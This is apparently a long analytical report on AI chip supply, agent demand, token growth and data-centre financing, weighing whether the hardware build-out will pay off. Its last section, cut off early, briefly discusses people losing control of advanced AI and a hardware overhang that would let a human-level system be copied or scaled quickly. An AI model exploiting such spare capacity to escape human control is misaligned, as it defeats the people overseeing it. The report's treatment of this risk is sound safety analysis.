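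OpenAI also provides some unusually direct evidence that other work was waiting for its chips. In August 2026, it restricted experiments with its Astra models because early tests suggested that they might have critical hacking abilities. The computing assigned to those models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% the following week, but researchers used more for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A company with plenty of spare chips would have had less reason to reassign them so quickly. However, this evidence covers only one week at one company, and it concerns research, which customers' demand for agents doesn't directly affect.

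### What the counts hide

These counts include only tokens that providers had enough hardware to process, so they leave out anyone providers turned away. If the total rose tenfold, the supply of tokens rose tenfold too.

Unmet demand should lead to rationing and higher prices. Epoch AI noted in May that Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, which could mean that chips are scarce only at peak hours. The price evidence is mixed. Huang reported in March that rents for old chips were rising, but Fortune reported in September that AI companies had been forced to cut the price of tokens.

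Tokens could grow tenfold on a chip stock that grew 3.3-fold if each token took about a third as much computing as it had a year earlier:

3.3 × 3 ≈ 10

The previous section estimated that better models and software reduce the computing needed for tasks of fixed difficulty threefold a year. That saving may not apply to the average token, because companies also introduced larger models. But the two growth rates are compatible with supply keeping up with demand, so comparing them doesn't establish that a shortage is growing. Epoch AI makes its comparison at a fixed model size and warns that nobody outside the companies knows which models processed the tokens.

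A token from a large model can take much more computation than one from a small model. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, while gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion. If a provider that had served only Kimi K2.6 added nine times as many tokens from gpt-oss-20b, its token count would rise tenfold, but the computation involving the models' parameters would only about double.

The mix of input and output matters even more for agents. Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for each output token at Google, so 1.2 billion tokens per second would include about 130 million output tokens. At the ratio in the median AgentX request, which has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, the same total would include fewer than 4 million. Most of an agent's input comes from the cache, so a switch from chatbots to agents can increase the token count many times over while computing rises much less.

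Forecasts of token use have the same problem and also depend on how long today's growth lasts. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects a 24-fold increase from 2026 to 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year, which is far slower than the growth in any of the recent counts. Over the same four years, tenfold annual growth would give a 10,000-fold increase, and growth at the rate of Google's API would give about 450-fold. But growth of 40% a quarter rarely lasts for years. Even a 24-fold increase would require a lot of new hardware if the computing per token stayed the same.

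### Faster in stock than in sales

Epoch AI's several growth rates for supply differ because they measure different things. The total computing power of all the AI chips in the world has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5-fold a year.

Much of the difference comes from 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100-class chips in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 a year later, according to Epoch AI. A trend measured from 2022 includes that surge, which companies can't repeat from today's much higher level.

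The total can grow faster than sales for a while, because each year's sales are large compared with the small stock from earlier years. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI's estimate of the world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the stock tripled during 2025, so it must have been about 5 million at the start of that year, and companies added about 10 million. If additions now grow 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires old chips, the stock develops like this:

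| End of year | Added during the year | Total stock | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 million | 15 million | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 63 million | 103 million | 2.6× |

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock of computing will slow towards that rate. Anyone who plans by extending the stock's 3.3-fold trend would expect about 160 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, over 50% more than that sales growth would produce.

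Sales may be slowing further. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this but can't distinguish it from chance, and any slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in quantity. Other suppliers are growing quickly. The computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped through Broadcom, which helps make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

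Capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than both measures of chips. Computing at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold in the same year, so the average chip could do about 1.8 times as much agent work for the same arithmetic speed, mainly because the newest racks have more memory and better links.

That bonus lasts only while these racks are replacing older designs. Once most of the world's chips are in such racks, adding more of them raises agent capacity no faster than it raises total computing. Agent capacity can then keep growing faster than computing only if each new generation improves memory and the links between chips more than it improves arithmetic speed.

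The table below sets the rates for supply beside those for demand.

| What is growing | Per year | Over four years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, Goldman Sachs forecast | 2.2× | 24× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 39× |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 120× |
| Tokens that the world's chips could write with one fixed model | 3.4× | 130× |
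| Capacity for agent work | 4.6× | 450× |
| Tokens through Google's API | 4.6× | 450× |
| Tokens across all providers | 10× | 10,000× |
| Huang's estimate of demand | 1,000× | 1 trillion× |

Agent capacity happened to grow at the same rate as Google's API traffic. If that traffic is typical of business demand for agents, supply kept up with demand over the past year without relying on better models.

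### Memory, power and two years of building

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the bottleneck in producing AI chips, according to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Chip designers want to put more HBM on each chip to suit agents, so a fixed supply of HBM would be enough for fewer chips. The amount of HBM that factories ship is therefore a better guide to future agent capacity than the number of chips.

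More computing also requires more electricity. According to The Decoder, the 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's power use at tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. At the power per H100-equivalent implied by The Decoder's figures, 103 million would need almost 70 gigawatts. Newer chips do more per watt, so the real figure should be lower, but companies would still have to find several times as much power in two years.

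Buildings take the longest to plan. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. If a company ran short of computing in December 2026 and started building one immediately, it would be ready around the beginning of 2029. Any data centre that will open in 2027 is already under construction, so supply over the next year or so is fairly predictable.

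Growth in the size of the largest AI data centres may be slowing. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known, has computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months, and on that trend it would reach 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then. A larger site may turn up, though a building of that size would be hard to hide for two years. Companies can also spread their chips over more sites, so slower growth in the largest site wouldn't by itself limit the world's total computing capacity.

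These limits take effect at different times. If memory factories expand before the power companies do, chips could sit in warehouses while customers wait for computing, and data centres will stand partly empty if they are ready before the chips are.

### AI 2027's hundred million chips

The compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has already provided one good test of how well forecasters can predict supply. It put the world's stock of AI chips at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and projected 100 million by December 2027, or growth of about 2.25-fold a year.

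On that path, the stock would have reached about 18 million by the end of 2025, somewhat more than Epoch AI's figure of just over 15 million. The forecast also seems to have started too high, because a stock that tripled from 5 million over the year would have been about 6.6 million in March. The stock then grew faster than forecast, so the gap had partly closed by December.

If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total at the end of 2027 will be 103 million, almost exactly what *AI 2027* predicted. The match is partly luck, because *AI 2027* started from too high a total and assumed too low a growth rate, and the two errors offset each other. Reaching 100 million also depends on sales growing at their recent pace for another year, despite all the limits described above.

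The same forecast expected each leading AI company to raise its share of the world's computing from 5–10% to 15–20% by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the 15 million total, which is roughly on course. These figures don't test the scenario's better-known predictions about what AI would do with the chips, because those depend on how capable the models become.

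### 168 hours a week

Li and Bye turn the supply of hardware into a number of workers. They project how much HBM factories will ship from 2025 through 2027 and work out how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory allows. Then they multiply:

**agents at once = number of chips × agents per chip**

An agent here means one session of a model that runs without a break. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so

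**full-time workers matched in hours = agents at once × 168 ÷ 40**

Each agent works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, so the 30 to 170 million agents mentioned in the previous section, which run the most capable models, would match the hours of about 140 million to 700 million employees. If the agents ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs much less computing power, the same hardware could support about 1.9 billion of them, matching the hours of 8 billion workers. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

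The number of chips behind the larger figure is at least plausible. In the AgentX test described earlier, each B300 chip ran 48 sessions. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 40 million chips. A B300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so these chips would equal about 100 million H100s. That is close to the increase of 98 million shown in the table of chip stocks over the same three years. The match is rough, because AgentX sessions include pauses and a GB300 in a full rack can do more than a B300.

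The conversion to workers is less reliable than the count of chips. Li and Bye assume that all the hardware runs agents, leaving none for training, search or chatbots. In another calculation, they assume that 20% of the computing serves paying customers. Using that share here would reduce the top models' contribution to between 28 million and 140 million full-time workers. Delays in building data centres could push some of this capacity past 2027.

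Hours are also a poor measure of output. Agents finish many tasks several times faster than people, so one agent-hour on those tasks produces as much as several human hours. But agents produce nothing useful on tasks they can't do, no matter how many hours they work.

OpenAI's figures show roughly how much demand would keep the hardware busy. If all 100 million US knowledge workers used agents as much as OpenAI's research staff did in August 2026, at 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of their own, the agents would work as many hours as 310 million full-time workers. That is well within the range for the top models.

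But people tend to use agents during the workday. If all those agents ran during the same eight hours, 310 million would be running at once, almost twice Li and Bye's highest estimate of what the hardware could support with top models. Customers could then face a shortage every afternoon while the same chips sat half idle at night. Users in other time zones and agents left running overnight would even out the demand.

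If 100 million people each used $600 of inference a day, as OpenAI's median researcher does, the total would be $15 trillion a year. Inference would have to become much cheaper, or agents much more useful, before ordinary offices used agents as heavily as an AI laboratory does.

Estimates that start from theory give a far wider range. One approach is to calculate how many copies of a model could run on the hardware that trained it. A training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days uses about 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If a human-level agent needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, that hardware could run about 580,000 agents. If an agent needs only as much computing as Kimi K2.6 uses to process 35 tokens per second, the hardware could run about 260 million, although time spent waiting for data from memory would reduce that number considerably.

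The approach also assumes that the agents run only on the cluster that trained them. At 40% of stated speed, that cluster would equal about 1.4 million H100s, or under 4% of the 40 million projected for the end of 2026. A company that could rent the rest could run almost 30 times as many copies. Li and Bye avoid both problems by starting from the total supply of chips and the computing needed to serve current models. But their answer applies to today's agents, which can't yet replace a typical office worker.

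### Short now, idle later

A shortage in 2026 could lead to a glut in 2028, because companies decide how much hardware to buy while customers are waiting, but the data centers open about two years later. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031. A company can't easily cancel such commitments if demand is lower than expected.

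A simple example shows how sensitive the outcome is. Suppose customers now want 120 units of computing and providers have 100. If supply grows 2.6-fold a year, providers have about 680 units in two years. Suppose also that better models and software cut the computing per token threefold a year. What customers then want depends on how fast their token use grows:

| Growth in tokens per year | Computing wanted after two years | Computing available | Result |
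|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× (Goldman Sachs) | 65 units | 680 units | 90% idle |
| 4.6× (Google's API) | 280 units | 680 units | 58% idle |
| 10× (all providers) | 1,330 units | 680 units | half of demand unmet |

In the first two rows, a shortage becomes a large glut without any fall in token use. But both rows assume that customers keep all the efficiency savings. If they spend the savings on larger models and more attempts at each task (the rebound effect described in the previous section), the computing per token might not fall. Token growth of 4.6-fold a year would then require about 2,500 units, nearly four times the supply. No public data are good enough to predict two years ahead which of these cases will occur.

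Some hardware could also be scarce while other hardware is in surplus. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage the most productive users, such as programmers, would pay more for the largest models, while everyone else would move to smaller and cheaper ones. The racks with the most memory, such as the GB300, might then be fully booked while older chips such as the H100, which hold few long contexts, sat idle.

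## Does the expected need justify the spending on hardware?

The expected need does not justify the spending by itself. The spending pays off only if customers pay more for agents' work than the hardware costs, and do so before the chips become outdated. A gigawatt of AI hardware in the United States has to earn roughly $10 billion a year. The companies that own such hardware seem to be getting that much in rent, but OpenAI, one of their largest tenants, is spending far more than it earns.

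### Four premises

The argument for a very large build-out goes like this:

1. Agents will be capable enough to do valuable work.
2. They will need as much computing as forecasters expect.
3. Customers will pay more for the work than it costs.
4. The hardware will earn back its cost before it is outdated.

Evidence that agents use a lot of computing supports only the second premise, and it can count against the third. Suppose a job is worth $20 to a customer. If an agent can do it with $2 of computing, the customer buys it, which creates demand for hardware. If the agent needs $50 of computing, the technical need is 25 times as large, but nobody buys the job, so it creates no demand for chips. Even if Huang's hundredfold and millionfold figures were right, they would not show whether the agents' work is worth what the computing costs.

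Some investors can do well even if the expected need does not justify the spending. A company that leases a data centre to a solvent tenant for 20 years gets its money back whether or not the tenant finds customers.

### Forty-one billion dollars a gigawatt

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a September 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data-centre campus drawing 1 GW costs about $41 billion. Scaled up from the paper's example of a smaller campus, the breakdown is about $28 billion for chips and other IT equipment, $11 billion for buildings and $2 billion for power infrastructure. The campus would hold about 5,850 GB300 racks, or 421,000 chips.

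Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, expects developers to complete 183 GW in the United States by 2032 and another 118 GW later. Investment in all these projects would total about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. No earlier American infrastructure boom was as large relative to the economy. A Chinese report on Van Nieuwerburgh's work, 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, gives 2.2% for the railways at their peak, and about 1.1% each for the interstate highways and for the internet and fibre-optic boom. Even if real economic growth reached 4% a year, the AI build-out would take about 3% of GDP.

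These totals describe what developers plan to build, which may differ from what anyone needs. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, which was based on announced and planned projects, estimated the cost at 2.8% of GDP. The estimate rose by almost a third in six months, and it could fall as quickly if developers cancelled projects.

The same draft notes that investment in AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all US economic growth in the last quarter of 2025. That indicates how much companies are spending, but not whether the spending will pay off, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it.

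Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet raised their combined capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. In a September paper, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the 2026 total above $800 billion. For the first time, that is more than the cash their businesses generate, so they have to borrow or find other investors to own the buildings.

### What a gigawatt has to earn

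Suppose a company builds a 1 GW campus and its investors want a return of 10% a year. The IT equipment lasts five years, within the three to six years that Epoch AI considers typical for AI chips. Assume also that the buildings and power infrastructure last 20 years and that electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour. The yearly payment that recovers a cost over *n* years with a return of *r* is

**yearly payment = cost × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))**

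| Item | Cost | Life | Must earn per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other IT equipment | $28 billion | 5 years | $7.4 billion |
| Buildings and power infrastructure | $13 billion | 20 years | $1.5 billion |
| Electricity for 1 GW, all year | | | $0.7 billion |
| Total | $41 billion | | $9.6 billion |

This comes to $2.60 per chip for every hour over five years. It is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate, given earlier, that a GB300 costs a large cloud company $2.31 an hour. Staff, repairs and taxes would add to the total.

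In the example, the amount the campus has to earn depends most on how long the chips last. It has to earn $13.5 billion a year if they last only three years, and $8.7 billion if they last six. Raising the required return to 15% brings the figure to $11.1 billion, and doubling the price of electricity brings it to $10.3 billion. An owner therefore gains more from an extra year of chip life than from halving the power bill.

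A steady $9.6 billion a year may also be too optimistic a target, because chips lose value while they still work. The computing that new chips offer per dollar has recently risen by 49% a year. If rents for old chips fell to match, they would drop by about a third each year. To pay for itself in five years, the IT equipment would then need to bring in $13.1 billion in the first year, falling to $2.7 billion in the fifth. The whole campus would need to bring in about $15 billion in its first year.

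Even in that fifth year, the chips would earn far more than their electricity costs, so the owner would keep them running whether or not the investment as a whole had made money. A surplus of chips therefore doesn't disappear when prices fall, and it can hold prices down for years.

OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of actual rents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, as its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If its capacity averaged 1.25 GW, it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt that year. OpenAI's president testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, and outside forecasters expected its capacity to reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of that year. Averaging capacity over the year again gives a similar cost per gigawatt.

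Rent of $13 billion is well above $9.6 billion but below the $15 billion that owners would need if rents were about to start falling by a third a year. At these prices, owners make money if chip rents hold up reasonably well.

### Anthropic breaks even and OpenAI doesn't

The tenants' finances matter because the rent ultimately has to come from their customers. Anthropic's figures below come from its filings for a stock-market listing, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is private, so its figures come from court testimony and from press reports collected in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, and Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

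| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at a yearly rate | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | about $50 billion (November) |
| Recent growth | 47% in one quarter | flat for two months |
| Operating loss, latest quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Spending on compute | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter | $50 billion planned for 2026 |
| Funds available | $146.6 billion, including credit | $130 billion |

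Anthropic is close to breaking even. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then a loss in the third that it blamed mainly on computing bought under short-term deals. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

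Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.07 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion and the compute bill was $5.6 billion.

OpenAI's position is much weaker. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year. OpenAI was already losing money on a large scale in 2025, when it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

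The pause in OpenAI's growth doesn't establish that people want less AI. Forlini attributes the pause at least partly to customers' poor reception of GPT-6.2, and reports that Google's new Neon model was gaining users. OpenAI also says its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. But its total revenue in November was about 20% below what it had expected, which shows how quickly one company's revenue can fall behind its plans for hardware.

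Anthropic has promised to spend even more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that nearly all of the $895.4 billion total is for compute and infrastructure, with payments running to 2045. About $214 billion of the total is in agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments. The $567 billion in Forlini's title is lower because it leaves out deals with SpaceX and the rent for Anthropic's own data centres.

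Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for compute in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and then about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. If compute keeps taking just under half of revenue, as it did in the second quarter, Anthropic will need about $240 billion a year in revenue, or 3.5 times its current rate. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, so it could easily reach this even if growth slows. If growth stopped for a year or two, as OpenAI's has for two months, the payments would become very hard to make.

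The whole American build-out needs far more revenue than the roughly $118 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI earn together. At $9.6 billion per gigawatt, its 183 GW would have to earn about $1.8 trillion a year, or around 5% of US GDP. Model companies also have to pay staff and other costs. If they all needed $2.07 of revenue for each dollar they spend on compute, their customers would have to spend about $3.6 trillion a year.

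That comparison is too harsh in one respect. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used to run other companies' models or to choose the advertisements and posts people see on social media, and some of it was profitable long before agents existed. But the case for growth on this scale depends mostly on agents, and advertising alone is unlikely to use another 183 GW.

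### Trillions at today's prices

Companies are building hardware as if revenue will grow faster than it has. Li and Bye, whose estimate of the number of agents appears in the previous section, calculated that the hardware produced through 2027 would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if only 20% of it served paying customers at current prices. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold annually.

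Customers who spent $1 trillion at current prices would therefore use only 4–8% of the hardware. Prices would have to fall by 62–81% for that sum to buy the full 20%.

A fall of that size wouldn't necessarily ruin the owners. By the previous section's estimate, the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 103 million H100s by the end of 2027, which would need at most about 70 GW. At $9.6 billion per gigawatt, the chips would have to earn about $670 billion a year, so revenue of $1 trillion would cover that amount and leave a third for everything else. Reaching $1 trillion would be harder. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue would have to grow more than eightfold in little over a year, unless other developers supplied a good share of the total.

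Current prices are a poor basis for such forecasts. Roodman found that the price of a given job was falling 13-fold a year. If that continues while better models and software cut the computing the job needs only threefold a year, each hour of computing spent on it will earn 77% less after a year. Companies have avoided this so far by selling new models that do harder work at higher prices, and they would have to keep doing so.

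Prices also reflect the current shortage, which the new hardware is supposed to end. To sell many times as much computing, providers will have to reach people whose work is less valuable to automate than that of today's heaviest users. Some of this pressure on prices is already visible in Anthropic's accounts, where discounts and price cuts on new models reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. In December, Amazon released an open model, Ergo, which other companies can run without paying a developer's profit margin.

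An agent's time is still cheap enough to allow a large market. At $2.60 an hour per chip and 48 agents per chip, as in the AgentX test, the hardware for an hour of an agent's work with DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about five cents. Li and Bye's figures imply that the most capable models need 11 to 63 times as much hardware, or roughly $0.60 to $3.40 an hour, which is a small fraction of most American wages. So where agents can do a job reliably, customers could easily pay more than the hardware costs. It is much less certain that there are enough such jobs to keep all the hardware in use.

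### When is it right to build too much?

Defenders of the spending often say that building too little is worse than building too much, because a company that runs short of chips loses customers and falls behind in research, while one with spare chips loses some money. Anthropic's prospectus lists failure to secure enough compute as a significant risk to the business.

Economists have a standard rule for such decisions. Let *S* be the profit a company loses for each gigawatt it is short, and *E* the cost of each gigawatt it can't use. If the probability that existing capacity will cover demand is *P*, another gigawatt loses *E* with probability *P* and gains *S* with probability 1 − *P*. The company should keep building until the two balance:

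***P* = *S* ÷ (*S* + *E*)**

If each gigawatt of shortage costs the company three times as much as each gigawatt of excess, it should build enough to have a 75% chance of covering demand. Suppose it expects demand to be between 2 and 10 GW, with every amount equally likely. It should then build 8 GW, although average demand would be only 6 GW. This would be the right decision even though more than 2 GW would stand idle on average.

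The rule makes the argument precise, but the 3-to-1 ratio doesn't follow from it. In the earlier example, a gigawatt costs about $9.6 billion a year in use and $8.9 billion idle, because an idle one uses no electricity. At Anthropic's second-quarter ratio, a gigawatt in use brings in $19.9 billion of revenue, or $10.3 billion more than it costs. That gives *P* = 10.3 ÷ (10.3 + 8.9), or 54%. At the third-quarter ratio, *P* is 43%, which would justify building slightly less than the company expects to need.

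These averages may understate the case for building more because they include the computing Anthropic uses for research. If half of its compute served customers and a new gigawatt served only customers, the new gigawatt would bring in twice the average revenue. The shortage would then cost about $30 billion and *P* would be 77%. All these figures leave out the company's other costs and any price cuts needed to attract more customers, so they probably make building look better than it is. Whether building is justified depends mostly on how much the *next* gigawatt would earn, which companies don't publish.

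A company can also limit its losses in either direction. If it has too few chips, it can rent more at short notice. Anthropic's filing states that this "currently costs significantly more" than computing under long contracts. If short-notice computing cost 50% more than the $9.6 billion in the example, the shortage would cost $4.8 billion per gigawatt instead of $10.3 billion, and *P* would fall to 35%.

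If a company has too many chips, it can rent out the extra ones. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX's AI division agreed to let Anthropic use all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Such deals make it much less risky to build too much, but only while other companies are short of computing capacity. In a general glut, every owner would be looking for customers at once. A glut would also hurt Anthropic, because some of its long contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

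### Three companies, one group of customers

The rule can be right for each company and still lead the industry to build too much. Suppose three companies each expect to need between 2 and 10 GW, and each builds 8 GW, for a total of 24 GW. If they are mostly uncertain about which of them will win the customers, total demand may be a fairly predictable 18 GW. A quarter of the hardware will then be idle whichever company wins.

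Customers seem to move quickly between developers. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, after customers welcomed GPT-6, while Anthropic's growth slowed. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slowdown to users' dislike of several of its models. OpenAI then disappointed in the fourth quarter. If each company plans its computing capacity around the quarters when it is ahead, their combined plans will exceed what the market needs.

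Sharing hardware would solve some of this, since chips can run any company's models with some adjustment. Cloud companies already share hardware by renting it to several developers, as SpaceX did. Long contracts for dedicated data centres make sharing harder, because each developer reserves enough capacity for its own best case.

### Suppliers who lend to their customers

Some companies also have several roles in these deals. In an article on the Anthropic prospectus, Forlini describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers. Broadcom could provide up to $42 billion of financing for Anthropic's infrastructure, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Nearly half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

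Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on its chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, though no user has paid for anything. The investment firm PIMCO warns that suppliers may be helping to pay for the demand that supports their own spending, and that this doesn't guarantee future demand.

Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, though, and a customer can still need what it buys with that money. A better test is how much money comes from outside the group of companies financing each other. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in a quarter is too large to be just its investors' money coming back, even though some of those investors use its models. OpenAI's dependence on new funding is more worrying, because it was having trouble raising even $20 billion after lowering its target.

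### Ninety per cent debt

Meta's Hyperion project, a 2 GW data centre in Louisiana, shows how companies can build on this scale without appearing to borrow. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion, so debt paid for about 90% of the project.

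Meta will rent the site from 2029 under a series of four-year leases that could run to 2049. If it leaves early and the site sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta has to make up the difference. Accounting rules let it leave both the future rent and this guarantee off its balance sheet for now. The debt pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. The extra interest comes to over $5 billion during the life of the loan.

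This is a large part of the industry's borrowing. The credit-rating firm Moody's, cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, found that the big cloud companies had $970 billion in lease commitments, including $660 billion off their balance sheets. 许 puts the debt in structures like Hyperion's at about $1.4 trillion and reports that banks hold roughly half of it.

When a data centre is built with debt, a modest shortfall in income can cause a serious loss. Hyperion's expected income is about 1.15 times its debt payments, so a fall of more than 13% would leave it unable to pay lenders from income alone. Meta's guarantee protects the lenders, but a guarantee from a financially weaker tenant would protect them less. Many data centres now depend on tenants' promises to pay. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482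 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start. Other companies borrow to build those sites because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

Lack of finance has not stopped the build-out so far, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that it is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Available finance makes building easier but doesn't make the investment sound, since lenders have also financed past booms that ended badly. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged in January that the risks to financial stability were moderate, but warned that the boom depends on AI companies meeting high expectations for earnings.

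### What old chips are worth

Loans and leases often last much longer than the hardware. Hyperion's debt runs until 2049, long enough for four or five generations of chips. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. A campus designed for today's racks may need expensive changes before it can power and cool later ones.

The best reply is that old chips have kept their value unusually well. Huang reported rising rents for six-year-old chips, and Epoch AI found in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% during the year. In the break-even example, an owner whose chips still earned full rent at six years old would make far more than 10% a year.

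Rising rents are good evidence that owners had not built too much by the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028. Rents rise in any shortage, and the hardware that companies ordered in response to this one is still arriving. The Epoch AI figure also doesn't separate old chips from new ones, and both reports date from before AI companies cut their prices and OpenAI's growth stalled. In *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, Bazilian (2026) argued in July that the most important signs were still unsettled, including how fully companies use their hardware and whether it generates enough cash.

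If rents fell, the chips would lose most of their value long before the buildings did. Investors in railways and fibre-optic cable lost money on lines that other people kept using for decades. A failed AI build-out would leave less behind, because about two-thirds of the money in an AI campus goes on equipment that may last only three to six years. The buildings and power lines would still be useful, and there would be plenty of cheap computing for a few years.

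### Good for whom?

Profit is the right test of hardware spending for shareholders but an incomplete one for governments, because an investment can be good for a company and bad for the country, or the reverse. If Anthropic spends $10 billion on hardware and wins $15 billion of business from OpenAI, its shareholders gain, but customers may get little that is new. If several companies build too much and sell computing at a loss, their investors lose money while AI users pay less.

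Some of the cost also falls on people who never chose to invest. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites research on state tax breaks for data-centre equipment, which leave other taxpayers with more to pay or fewer services. Based on the figure in his September paper that 200 megawatts is as much electricity as 170,000 American households use, 183 GW would match the use of about 156 million households, more than the country has. If a utility builds power stations and lines for a campus that later closes, its other customers may have to pay for them, unless the contract makes the developer pay. Banks, insurers and pension funds could also pass on losses.

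A government might still want more hardware than the market would build. It could value domestic computing for defence, scientific research or independence from other countries' data centres, and those benefits may not appear in any company's revenue. But each purpose would need its own estimate of how much computing it requires. A military need for a few secure data centres doesn't justify 183 GW, and wanting to stay ahead of China doesn't show that three American companies should each build for the same customers.

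Whether public money is justified depends on what the subsidy changes. Companies that expect to earn two dollars for each dollar they spend on compute would probably build without a tax break, in which case the state pays for something it would have got anyway. A subsidy is easier to defend when it buys something that developers would otherwise leave out, such as computing time for universities or power lines that other customers can use if the data centre closes.

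## Would more hardware make advanced AI safer or more dangerous?

A data centre can earn back its cost and still add to the danger that people lose control of advanced AI. Some people argue that moving quickly is safer because it makes progress gradual. That would be a reason for companies to use the chips they have, but little reason to make more. How much danger extra chips would add depends largely on whether AI systems that do AI research will need them for experiments, and the evidence on that is limited.

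### A backlog of chips

If researchers discover how to build human-level AI when companies already own 100 times the hardware that one system needs, the companies could run 100 copies at once, or soon train a much larger version. If they had only enough hardware for one system, they would have to wait for factories to make more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a surplus a hardware overhang in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and gave it as one reason why AI might advance very quickly from human level to far beyond it.

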